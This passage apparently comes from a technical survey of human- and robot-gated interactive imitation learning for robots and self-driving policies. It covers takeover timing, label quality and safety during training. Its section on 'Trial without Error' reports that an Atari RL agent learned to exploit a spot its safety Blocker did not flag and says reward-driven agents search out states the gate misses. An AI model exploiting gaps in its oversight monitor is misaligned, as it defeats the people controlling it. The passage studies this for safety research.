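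This is good evidence that robot gating helps when one person supervises several robots. It is weaker evidence on whether the person or the robot better chooses when to switch control if the person can give one robot their full attention. That was the case in the earlier ring experiment, where HG-DAgger was safer during training.

With ThriftyDAgger, each robot also spent an average of 26 of its 350 steps idle while it waited for help. This did no harm because the ring does not move while the robot waits.

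### Adjusting the request to the expert's first actions

Fewer, longer takeovers reduce the burden on the human, but they can also fill the training data with behavior the policy already performs well. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a gate for VLA policies that uses the start of each takeover to estimate whether the request came too early or too late.

TimelyDAgger monitors the features that pass from the policy's vision-language model to the module that generates the robot's movements. Zhao and colleagues argue that camera images can look unusual long before the robot needs help, while odd actions may appear only after it has made a mistake.

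1. Collect the features that the policy produces on successful demonstrations, and compute their mean $\mu$.
2. Use principal component analysis to find a limited number of directions that account for most of the variation in these features.
3. At each check, take the current features $z$, subtract $\mu$ and remove the part that lies along those directions. The length of what remains is the score:

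$$s=\|(I-P)(z-\mu)\|,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $P$ keeps only the part along the chosen directions.

Suppose the feature vector has three numbers, and the demonstrations vary almost entirely in the first two. The score is 0.5 whether the current features differ from the mean by (3, 1, 0.5) or by (30, 10, 0.5). The monitor can therefore fail to flag a very unusual state if that state differs from the demonstrations only in directions in which they already varied.

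TimelyDAgger sets the initial threshold $\gamma$ to a high quantile of the maximum scores from separate successful runs, much as in conformal prediction. When the score exceeds the threshold, the expert takes over and finishes the episode, so the method has no rule for returning control.

For the first few actions after a takeover, the computer also records what the policy would have done. Two cues then adjust the threshold.

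- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last motion, for example by pulling back an arm that had moved too far forward, the request probably came too late. The cue $y$ is +1.
- If the expert does not undo anything and the policy's proposals match the expert's actions throughout, the request probably came too early. The cue is −1.

In all other cases, $y=0$. After takeover $i$, the new threshold is

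$$\gamma_{i+1}=\gamma_i\,e^{-\beta y_i},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2.00 and $\beta$ is 0.1. After a late request, the threshold falls to $2.00\times e^{-0.1}=1.81$, so a smaller deviation will trigger the next request. If that request comes too early, the threshold rises back to 2.00.

This feedback takes little extra effort to collect because it comes from takeovers that the expert performs anyway. However, an episode without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the robot failed. If a series of "later" cues raises the threshold so high that the gate stops requesting takeovers, the resulting failures will not lower it.

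The "earlier" cue also depends on the expert being able to undo the motion. A driver who takes control ten metres before the roadblock will brake and swerve, but won't drive backwards. A reversal test might therefore give no cue, even though the request came far too late.

### Measuring the useful part of a takeover

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to judge timing without retraining the policy. The Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio (TASR) is the share of the expert's recorded actions that demonstrate what the policy needs to learn:

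$$\text{TASR}=\frac{\text{expert actions that match the target stage}}{\text{all expert actions kept for training}}.$$

To compute this measure, the researchers change one thing about a task, such as the position of a drawer handle, so they know which stage will be difficult. They mark that stage in a successful reference run and align each takeover with that run. An expert action counts if it falls in the marked stage and the robot is close enough to the reference.

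Suppose a task takes 120 actions and the difficult stage runs from action 41 to action 70. An expert who takes over at the start of the task demonstrates 30 relevant actions out of 120, a TASR of 25 per cent. Taking over just before the difficult stage gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent. Taking over 20 actions into it gives 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent, before counting any extra actions needed to undo a mistake.

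Computing the ratio requires a person to mark a known weakness in the policy, so the ratio suits controlled experiments better than ordinary training, where nobody knows in advance where the policy will perform poorly.

### What better timing achieved

Zhao and colleagues used 11 simulated manipulation tasks in which an object's position, orientation or identity differed from the original training data. They tested one VLA policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, on all 11 tasks and two others on two tasks each, for 15 policy-task combinations. For every method, they added the same number of expert actions to the training data. The table shows averages over the 11 tasks with $\pi_{0.5}$, calculated from the published results.

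| Source of the expert data | Average TASR | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | 32% | 46% |
| Human-gated rule | 32% | 46% |
| Diff-DAgger | 38% | 52% |
| TimelyDAgger | 52% | 70% |

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations. Its lead over training on complete demonstrations ranged from 3 points on a stacking task to 81 points on a task where complete demonstrations produced a success rate of zero. In 13 combinations, its monitor was also better than the five others tested at ranking failed runs above successful ones.

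In the simulations, a program supplied the expert's actions, and a rule triggered by failure stood in for human gating. That rule takes over late by design, so its poor results do not show that the gate times takeovers better than an attentive person would.

In a separate experiment to test timing alone, the expert took over at one of six fixed steps, whatever the robot was doing, on a drawer task with an object in an unfamiliar pose. With the same number of expert actions for training, success rose from 42 per cent when the expert took over immediately to 78 per cent when the expert took over at step 80. This is the clearest evidence that an early takeover can waste demonstrations. TimelyDAgger reached 66 per cent in the main results for what appears to be the same task, so its gate may still be some way from the best timing.

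Within each combination, methods with a higher TASR usually produced better policies. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, although each correlation compared only four methods. TASR is less useful for comparing tasks. On a task with unfamiliar objects, TimelyDAgger had a TASR of 92 per cent, but its policy succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 48 per cent achieved with complete demonstrations.

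Adjusting the threshold improved both TASR and success on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues compared it with a fixed threshold. On a real robot, the policy had to pick up a cable, pass it between grippers and plug it into a board that was not in its usual place. TimelyDAgger did better than human gating and complete demonstrations at both new board positions. However, the results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method, which are weaker evidence than 30 trials chosen in advance.

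### When people take over late

People also take over late when they decide the timing themselves. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* reports that, during data collection, experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover.

They measured the effect of delayed takeovers on a simulated humanoid robot, with a trained policy as the expert. HG-DAgger received the same amount of expert data at low, average and high delay. As the delay increased, the learned policy's reward fell from 4,165 to 3,714 and then 3,343, and its termination rate roughly tripled between the lowest and highest delay. Late takeovers thus made the expert data less useful.

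Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the expert to rate each takeover afterwards on a four-level urgency scale.

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. The agent made a serious mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, slowed down a lot or missed a clear opportunity.
3. The agent would have crashed or otherwise failed without immediate action.
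4. The agent had already crashed, or the expert took over too late to prevent failure.

LfDI treats the rating as the amount of accumulated error that the expert tolerated before stepping in, and uses it to compare short stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3 and another passed without one while the expert's tolerance was at level 2, the first must contain more error. But if one stretch passed without a takeover at level 4 and another ended in a takeover at level 1, LfDI can't tell which had more error. The first could be worse, because the expert was willing to accept more.

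A network learns a cost for each state and action from these comparisons. If the costs in two stretches add up to $c_i$ and $c_j$, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

$$P(i\text{ worse than }j)=\frac{e^{c_i}}{e^{c_i}+e^{c_j}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. If the first stretch was worse, training increases the gap between the totals. Unlike Spencer and colleagues' labels, the method doesn't require deciding in advance which steps before a takeover were bad.

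A second loss prevents the network from learning unrealistic costs. It adds random noise to expert actions and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to imitate the expert where expert actions exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

The researchers tested LfDI with human experts in three simple driving simulations. The table gives the share of test runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

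| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The improvement on the highway is large, and the car also travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. At the junction, the improvement is small and LfDI completed the task no more often. Besides the urgency ratings, the highway result depended on the noise loss and on additional recordings of the policy driving unsupervised, which the other methods could not all use in the same way. Without the noise loss, 99 per cent of runs ended early, and without the additional recordings, 50 per cent did.

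The quality of the ratings also mattered. When the researchers replaced each expert's rating with the tolerance level requested beforehand, 58 per cent of highway runs ended early. This is still better than HG-DAgger, but it shows that people do not intervene exactly when instructed to. LfDI can reduce the damage late takeovers do to training, but it cannot prevent the crashes that lead to level 4 ratings.

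### Seeing the robot's next movement

A person could take over earlier if they knew what the robot was about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that shows the robot's planned path in the real workspace. Coloured points show where the gripper's two tips will go and whether the gripper will open or close.

In PHIL, the policy plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and makes a new plan every half-second. If the planned path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger to take over. The headset keeps showing what the policy would do, so the operator can release the trigger once the next plan looks acceptable. Judging a whole plan is a more informative test for returning control than AIM's, which requires agreement on only a single action.

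The preview also provides training data. For each plan the operator rejects, PHIL records the robot's actual movement over the next 1.5 seconds from the same state. Training increases the policy's preference for that movement over the rejected plan.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four real manipulation tasks, with five episodes of corrections in each condition. With a diffusion policy, PHIL's average success rate was 70 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for HG-DAgger without the preview. With a VLA policy, the rates were 77 and 58 per cent.

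In these comparisons, both the timing of takeovers and the way the policy learns from them vary. A smaller experiment separates the effects of the two. The table shows average success over the four tasks, each with 25 test runs.

| How the policy learned from corrections | Without preview | With preview | Three episodes without, two with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference for the correction over the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

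With ordinary imitation, the preview made almost no difference to success, but it helped when training also used the rejected plans. A mixture of early and late takeovers worked best for imitation, perhaps because the policy also needs some examples of recovery. The same mixture worked very poorly with preference training, and the experiment does not show why.

Late takeovers had another side effect. A policy that learns from many recoveries may start to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted these movements in policies trained by ordinary imitation, over 120 successful runs for each kind of data. Policies trained on takeovers without the preview made 214, and those trained on takeovers with the preview made 21.

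Even with the preview, the operator must pay constant attention, because they still decide when to intervene. The preview also shows only the next 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 miles per hour travels about 33 metres. Its planned path would not reach the roadblock until the car had passed the forty-metre point, where the expert starts to change lanes.

### Earlier for safety than for teaching

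For teaching, the expert should take control shortly before the part the policy cannot do. Safety also requires the takeover request to come early enough to allow for the expert's reaction time, variation in that time, and errors in the gate's estimate.

Suppose the policy drives well until 40 metres before the roadblock, where it fails to start its lane change. At 22 metres per second, a person who needs three seconds to take control must receive the request 106 metres before the roadblock to be in control by then. Some people may need five seconds, so the request would have to come at 150 metres to give them enough time. The person who needs only three seconds would then take over at 84 metres and drive 44 metres of straight road that the policy could have handled.

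Those two seconds are wasted as teaching, but wasting them is much better than crashing. TimelyDAgger's update doesn't reflect this difference. It moves the threshold by the same proportion after either cue, so the threshold settles where "too late" and "too early" are equally common. A safety gate could use a larger step after a late request than after an early one. If that step were nine times as large, about one in ten cues would be "too late" once the threshold settled. Even that would be too many near a roadblock, where a late request may cause a crash without producing a cue at all.

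The expert can also take over early without putting every action into the training data. The computer can compare the policy's proposed actions with the expert's, as TimelyDAgger already does, and leave out the opening steps where they agree. This would keep the demonstrations focused on what the policy needs to learn, but the expert would still spend the same amount of time driving.

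## Why demonstrations from these states can teach more

A demonstration can be flawless and still teach the policy nothing. If the car already keeps its lane on the open straight, another minute of perfect driving there will not help it pass the roadblock. For choosing states, the useful meaning of demonstration quality is the improvement in the trained policy per expert action:

$$q=\frac{S(\pi_{\text{after}})-S(\pi_{\text{before}})}{n}.$$

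Here $S$ is a measure of performance, such as the success rate, and $n$ is the number of expert actions added to the training data. If 500 actions raise the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent, their quality is 0.02 percentage points per action. If the policy had already succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, the same actions could have added at most 5 percentage points. Quality therefore depends on what the policy can already do as well as on the recorded actions.

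A more skilled expert also does not always give more useful demonstrations. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) used two programs as experts for SimLingo, a driving policy that works from a front camera. On a benchmark of simulated routes, PDM-Lite succeeded 92 per cent of the time driving alone, and RoG-Expert 82 per cent. After training on PDM-Lite's takeovers, the policy succeeded on 67 per cent of routes, up from 66 per cent before training. After training with RoG-Expert, it succeeded on 74 per cent. The two set-ups also differed in when the expert took over, so the expert's plans may not explain the whole gap.

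### Where a policy loses performance

In the argument behind DAgger's guarantee, the policy takes over the expert's episode one step at a time, and each handover adds at most a fixed cost. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, replaces that upper limit with an exact amount:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[Q^*_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))-V^*_t(s_t)\big].$$

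$V^*_t(s)$ is the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode if the expert drives all the way. $Q^*_t(s,a)$ is the expected cost if the car first takes action $a$ and the expert drives from the next step. The average is over the states the policy reaches when it drives alone.

This follows because $Q^*_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))$ equals the cost of the current step plus the expected value of $V^*_{t+1}$ in the next state. Each term of the sum is then the cost of one step, plus $V^*$ after the step, minus $V^*$ before it. Over a whole episode, the $V^*$ terms cancel except for the first, which is the expert's expected total cost. The sum therefore equals the policy's total cost minus the expert's.

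If the expert is deterministic, a term is zero whenever the policy chooses the expert's action. Grouping the terms by state, with the time left counted as part of the state, gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_s N(s)\,e(s)\,c(s).$$

$N(s)$ is the average number of times per episode that the policy visits state $s$, $e(s)$ is the probability that its action there differs from the expert's, and $c(s)$ is the average extra cost of such an error. With continuous steering the two actions almost never match exactly, so in practice one would count only differences above some size, which makes the equation approximate.

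The table applies the formula to a 100-step episode, with a cost of 1 for every step that the car spends wrecked or off the road. The policy errs equally often on the open road and in front of the roadblock. Errors on the open road rarely matter, but an error in front of the roadblock wrecks the car with 40 steps left.

| Where the car is | Steps per episode, $N$ | Error rate, $e$ | Cost of an error, $c$ | Contribution |
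|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 87 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Just before the roadblock | 5 | 0.04 | 40 | 8 |
| Wrecked | 8 | any | 0 | 0 |

The five steps before the block account for 99 per cent of the shortfall. Halving the error rate there would cut the shortfall by 4 steps per episode, but halving it on the open road would cut it by about 0.03. The last row contributes nothing because no action can help a wrecked car, so demonstrations from that state would be worthless. Once the policy has mastered the approach to the block, $e$ is zero and demonstrations there would be worthless too, even though a mistake would be just as dangerous.

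### Selecting states changes their weight

Behaviour cloning minimises an average over the recorded states. If $n(s)$ of the $n$ examples come from state $s$, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\|^2=\sum_s\frac{n(s)}{n}\,\|\pi(s)-a^*(s)\|^2,$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the expert's action. The cost $c(s)$ appears nowhere in it. A steering error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to an example's loss on the open straight and beside the block alike. If 95 per cent of the examples come from ordinary driving, training can accept a fairly large error before the block in exchange for a slight improvement everywhere else.

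Multiplying each example's loss by $c(s)$ would correct this, but nobody knows $c(s)$ in advance. A gate approximates the correction by changing $n(s)$. Six labels from the approach to the block affect the loss as much as one label with six times the weight, and they also cover more of the situations that can arise there. Weights matter less for a network large enough to fit every example, because it can reduce one error without increasing another. Extra labels still help such a network in situations that its other examples don't cover.

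Even choosing states without regard to danger can help, as long as they are states the policy visits. The one-label-per-round method in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* picks each state at random from the policy's own latest run. This brings the data into line with $N(s)$ but leaves out $c(s)$. After $N$ labels, the guarantee limits the shortfall to roughly

$$\frac{u\,T\log B}{N},$$

where $u$ is the largest cost of a single error, $T$ is the length of the episode and $B$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Suppose that an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one from an ordinary demonstration, and that the total cost of an episode is at most $R$. The limit for behaviour cloning at the same expense is then $RT\log B/(CN)$, so interactive labels have the better guarantee if $C$ is below $R/u$. With $R=100$ and $u=1$, they could cost up to a hundred times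 as much. Beside a roadblock where $u=90$, they could cost only 1.1 times as much.

The method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated robot tasks, with trained networks as experts. Its guarantee assumes that every error reduces performance by the worst-case amount $u$, but the actual shortfall depends on how much an error matters in each state. A gate that concentrates labels on the states where errors matter most might therefore do better than the guarantee suggests, but the proof does not cover such gates.

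### How many of the labels are critical

Even a mediocre gate can change the data a great deal. Take 10,000 states, of which 5 per cent are safety-critical, and a gate that flags 80 per cent of the critical states and 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 400 of the 500 critical states and 950 of the 9,500 others. The share of critical states among the requests is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1}=0.296.$$

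Of 1,000 requested labels, about 296 come from critical states, compared with 50 without selection. About 70 per cent of the requests are false alarms because ordinary states are much more common. If the gate flagged 30 per cent of ordinary states instead of 10 per cent, the number of critical labels would fall to 123.

If the policy's error rate in each part of the road is inversely proportional to the number of labels from it, selection cuts the error rate before the block to about a sixth of what unselected labels would give. It also raises the error rate on the open road by about a third, because that part gets 704 labels instead of 950. Given the harm that errors do in each part of the road example, the improvement before the block far outweighs the extra errors on the open road.

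The calculation leaves out the one in five critical states that the gate misses. These states get no labels however long training continues, whereas 1,000 unselected labels would include about ten from them. If the policy cannot generalise to them from the states the gate flags, their share of the shortfall, 1.6 of the 8 steps, remains. A grey roadblock that the gate never flags is one such case. Drawing a tenth of the labels at random would lower the number of critical labels only from 296 to about 272, and about one of those would come from the missed states. ASkDAgger's random requests serve to collect labels from states like these.

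The example also treats each request as one label. In a real takeover, the expert keeps driving for a while, and the share of useful actions depends on when the takeover starts and ends. TimelyDAgger's supervision ratio measures this share.

### Giving corrections more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) adjusted the weights directly in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. They developed Intervention Weighted Regression for robot tasks with bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of movements succeeds. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to put a rod through a hole. In the other, it had to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Operators watched the arm through a web browser and took over by holding down a button on a smartphone and moving the phone to steer.

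Mandlekar and colleagues reasoned that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back once it is through. The timing of takeovers therefore indicates which states matter. The method keeps the human's actions in one dataset, $\mathcal{D}_I$, and the policy's own actions in another, $\mathcal{D}_R$, and draws equal numbers of examples from each:

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_I}\|\pi(s)-a\|^2+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\|\pi(s)-a\|^2.$$

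With 1,000 human actions and 9,000 policy actions, each human action counts nine times as much as each policy action. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the same number of samples from complete human demonstrations, and this held for several operators. This supports the idea that corrections are better training data per action than complete demonstrations, at least in tasks with clear bottlenecks.

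HG-DAgger, by contrast, discards the policy's own actions. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this can change the policy's behaviour so much between rounds that it makes new mistakes that no operator has yet shown it how to correct. Keeping the policy's actions holds the new policy close to the old one, but the loss then treats all of those actions as correct, including the ones that made the operator take over. Spencer and colleagues' method avoids this by labelling the last steps before a takeover as bad.

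The weight also depends on how rare takeovers are, regardless of how dangerous the states were. If human actions make up 1 per cent of the data, each counts 99 times as much as a policy action, and a few clumsy corrections could have a large influence.

### Retraining on requested demonstrations alone

When two gates lead to different policies, the cause may include differences in how long the policies drove or the order in which they learned, as well as differences in the data. Cai and colleagues removed the first two differences by separating the demonstrations that AIM had requested from the rest of its training and testing them on their own.

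1. After training, they took AIM's store of expert actions in the order in which it had collected them.
2. They kept the first $T$ state-action pairs, for various values of $T$ up to 2,000.
3. They removed all pairs from the warm-up, when the expert had decided when to take over, so that only the gate's requests remained.
4. They trained a new policy from scratch on these pairs by behaviour cloning, without letting it drive during training.
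5. They measured how often the new policy succeeded and plotted this against $T$.

Cai and colleagues compared the curve with one for data from the human-gated PVP, and the two nearly coincided. They conclude that the demonstrations AIM requests are at least as informative as those collected under continuous supervision.

The evidence supports only the claim that AIM selects states as well as the expert does. That is still useful, because the expert did not have to watch while AIM collected its data.

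A network expert, not a person, made the "human-gated" selection, and AIM's gate learns to predict that expert's takeovers, so we would expect similar data if it learned well. A useful control would have been the same number of states drawn at random from the same runs, each labelled with the expert's action, but Cai and colleagues do not report one. Without it, we cannot tell from the test how much of the data's value comes from selecting states and how much from labelling any states the policy visits.

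### Poor labels in critical states

The argument so far assumes that the expert's label is right. A neural network expert can supply its usual action in any state, whether or not it has control, but people find this much harder. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that for a 30-second task at 20 actions per second, a person would have to relabel 600 states after every attempt, estimating each movement from a recording.

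Labelling during the run is also difficult because, as Kelly and colleagues explain, people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. If the policy has control throughout, the person's steering has no effect, so they cannot tell whether they have turned too far. If control switches at random, as in some versions of DAgger, the vehicle responds only some of the time. Drivers perceive this as a delay in the steering and tend to compensate by steering too hard. Pilots can cause an aircraft to oscillate in a similar way by repeatedly overcorrecting.

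In Kelly and colleagues' driving simulation, DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more often. They suspect that the perceived delay made the labels worse, which is plausible, but they did not measure label quality. If they are right, labels given without control are least reliable in fast, critical situations, where the driver depends most on feedback.

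Zhong and colleagues found that a computer expert can also give bad labels just before a failure. They let SimLingo drive in the simulator CARLA until it collided with something, and the expert, PDM-Lite, then took over. They also had PDM-Lite plan what to do for each frame before the collision, and used a simple model of the car to predict each plan's outcome.

| Frames | Plans examined | Plans with a predicted collision |
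|---|---|---|
| Last 20 before takeover (1 second) | 5,568 | 43.2% |
| Last 40 before takeover (2 seconds) | 9,565 | 29.6% |
| First 40 after takeover | 20,845 | 0.47% |

The 20-frame sample is probably part of the 40-frame sample. If so, about 11 per cent of the plans from the earlier of the two seconds led to a predicted collision, which means the labels get worse as the crash approaches. A policy that learns from all of them will learn many plans that would not have prevented the crash.

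The contrast with the last row is partly due to which moments were chosen. The takeover came after a collision, so the earlier frames were the most dangerous and the later frames showed recovery. Recovery may have been impossible from some of the earlier states. Zhong and colleagues also found a weakness in the expert, which follows a fixed route and responds to an expected collision mainly by braking. Braking sometimes failed to prevent a collision that the expert could have avoided by steering slightly to one side.

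RoG-Expert checks its advice before giving it. If the model predicts that braking will not prevent a collision, the program tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to 3 metres. Inside junctions it also tries slowing down instead of stopping. It uses the first plan that stays within the permitted lanes and avoids a predicted collision. If no plan does both, it uses full braking.

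RoG-Expert also plans only around vehicles in the policy's field of view. PDM-Lite might brake for a car approaching from behind, outside the view of SimLingo's front camera. SimLingo would then learn to brake for no visible reason. Zhong and colleagues discard the labels before a collision if the vehicle responsible was out of view.

The policy trained with these checked labels from before the takeover succeeded on 73.5 per cent of routes, compared with 68.0 per cent when it learned only from what happened afterwards. The reported number of failures suggests that the benchmark has a little over 200 routes, so the difference is about a dozen routes. This is moderate evidence that labels from just before a failure are valuable if they are checked. The check is approximate because it uses a model in which other traffic does not react to the car.

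### Corrections that are only partly reliable

Even a person who has control may correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this on real robots controlled by a VLA policy. In one task, a two-armed robot had to plug in a phone charger, and people corrected one of its arms. The spread of their corrections was about three times as large in the most variable of the arm's seven joints as in the most consistent.

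BEE doesn't use the corrections as actions to copy. A separate network predicts how a person would correct the policy's proposed movement and how much such corrections vary in each component. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, within a limit on how far it may depart from the predicted correction. The departure is

$$\rho=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is component $i$ of the robot's action, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected value, $\sigma_i$ is the predicted spread and $D$ is the number of components. Suppose that the spread is 0.1 in one joint and 0.3 in another, and the robot departs from the correction by 0.1 in both. The first joint adds 1 to the sum and the second adds 0.11. The robot therefore has to follow people closely where they are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere.

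In a second task, the robot had to hang up a bag of snacks. The original policy never succeeded, whereas BEE succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. The variant that used the raw corrections as direct targets had one of the two lowest success rates among the variants. A variant that treated all components alike also did much worse than BEE on this task, but no worse on the charger task, where success was already close to 100 per cent.

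Human corrections can temporarily make a policy worse. The charger policy succeeded in 90 per cent of trials before the extra training. With an earlier method that replaces the policy's proposals with human corrections, its success rate fell to 58 per cent after the same amount of robot data as BEE used. It needed about three times as much data to reach 97 per cent. The methods differ in several ways, so the corrections may not explain the whole drop.

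A large spread also doesn't prove that people were careless. They may have moved a joint differently because the situations differed, or because its exact position didn't matter. Whatever the cause, copying every component equally closely teaches the policy variation it doesn't need. In a critical state, that variation can use up the small margin for error.

### Keeping ordinary skill

Training on corrections alone can also make the policy worse at the rest of the task. If every label comes from the approach to the roadblock, the loss doesn't penalize drifting on the open road, and changes to the network's weights can undo what it learned earlier. The road example understates this risk because it treats the number of visits to each state, $N$, as fixed. If the car can no longer keep its lane, it will reach the roadblock from new positions, so $N$ changes along with $e$.

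Goecks and colleagues compared the two kinds of data in a simulated drone-landing task. Four people each trained policies from scratch with complete demonstrations, with interventions only, or with demonstrations in the first half of the episodes and interventions in the second. After 20 episodes, the combined approach landed successfully in 90 per cent of test runs, compared with 76 per cent for demonstrations alone. It also used 38 per cent fewer human actions. Averaged over all amounts of training, its success rate per human action was 1.84 times that of demonstrations alone.

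This comes close to a direct measurement of demonstration quality, although four participants are very few. Interventions alone did worst, but those policies started from random behaviour, so the result shows that corrections are a poor way to learn the basics, which is a different problem from forgetting them. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* supports this theoretically. Its hybrid method rules out policies that contradict the recorded demonstrations before it collects labels. In one constructed problem, this takes fewer labels than using either source alone.

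Developers of large policies usually keep the original data in the training mix. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold several kinds of clothing using both ordinary demonstrations and corrections that people made when the robot failed. Zhong and colleagues mixed three parts new data with one part old to prevent forgetting. On the familiar scenarios of a second driving benchmark, their policy's success rate went from 79 to 80 per cent, while its driving score fell slightly, from 82.6 to 80.2. The policy seems to have kept most of its ordinary skill, but their ablation tests did not include a policy trained without the old data, so it is unknown how much the mixing helped.

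The right mix of takeover and ordinary data probably depends on how much of the ordinary task the takeovers already cover. AIM's expert drove about a quarter of all steps in the main driving test, and a new policy could learn to drive from those takeovers alone. A gate that requested takeovers only in the last few metres before a roadblock would collect almost no data on bends or lane keeping, so its data would need to be mixed with far more ordinary driving.

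## Effects on safety during and after training

A claim that one of these methods is safer can refer to harm in three situations. The first is training, while the policy is still poor and only the gate and the expert prevent accidents. In the second, the trained policy drives alone. In the third, the trained policy drives with its gate still running and a human available.

Researchers could truthfully report a system's safety during training, after training on its own, or after training with human help, and these figures can differ. Suppose the car on the roadblock course crashes 6 times in 400 training episodes. Once trained, it crashes in 8 per cent of runs when driving alone and in 1 per cent with its gate and a driver. Similarly, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts at the ring task without help and in all 20 attempts with help.

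Improving one of the three quantities can also worsen another. If the expert drives every training episode, training is as safe as the expert, but the resulting behaviour-cloned policy may crash often when it drives alone. DAgger allows crashes during training but produces a better final policy. Which quantity matters most depends on how long the policy stays in use. At a crash rate of 1 per cent, a policy would crash about once in 100 trips, fewer than the six crashes in training, but about a hundred times in 10,000 trips.

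### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to eliminate harm during training. Its agents learned three Atari games by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations, but a person could overrule them, much as in a takeover. The researchers chose one outcome in each game to stand in for a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

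1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches the game at reduced speed and sees each action before the game carries it out.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
3. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these decisions which actions the person would block.
4. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold so that it should miss no catastrophe, even if it also blocks some harmless actions.
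5. The Blocker replaces the person for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

The Blocker works like a gate that also supplies the safe action, so nobody has to respond to a request.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of fifty, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

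Road Runner was harder partly because an agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An earlier version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote, a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the average death rate was a twentieth of what it had been.

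An agent that learns from rewards will in effect search for dangerous situations that the gate misses whenever they bring more reward. An agent that only imitates an expert has no such incentive, although it can still enter one of these situations by accident. In Pong, where avoiding the forbidden zone did not reduce the agent's reward, the Blocker worked for every agent the researchers tried, including one that they had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

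The human labour was the larger obstacle. If $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, the total time is

$$C=t\,\rho\,N.$$

In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples with such an agent from the start would have taken about 110 days. Training the gate therefore takes longer with a safer agent, because the gate, like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, needs examples of failures, and a safer agent produces fewer of them.

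"Trial without Error" estimated that an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. The paper concluded that its method would not scale as it stood. One of the remedies it suggested was to let the person take a break whenever the agent was far from danger, provided that the rule for calling them back never missed a new kind of catastrophe.

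### Self-aware active learning in driving

Later robot-gated methods contain such a rule, but every one sometimes misses. A recent example is SAGE, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the expert's takeovers. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to adapt competent driving policies to new conditions.

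SAGE trains several networks to predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation if the car takes a given action. Its gate uses two signals. The first, which the researchers call fear, is

$$F=\beta\,\hat c+(1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted chance of a violation, $\hat\sigma$ is the networks' uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The second, curiosity, is the error in predicting the next state. It does not trigger requests by itself but lowers the threshold for fear:

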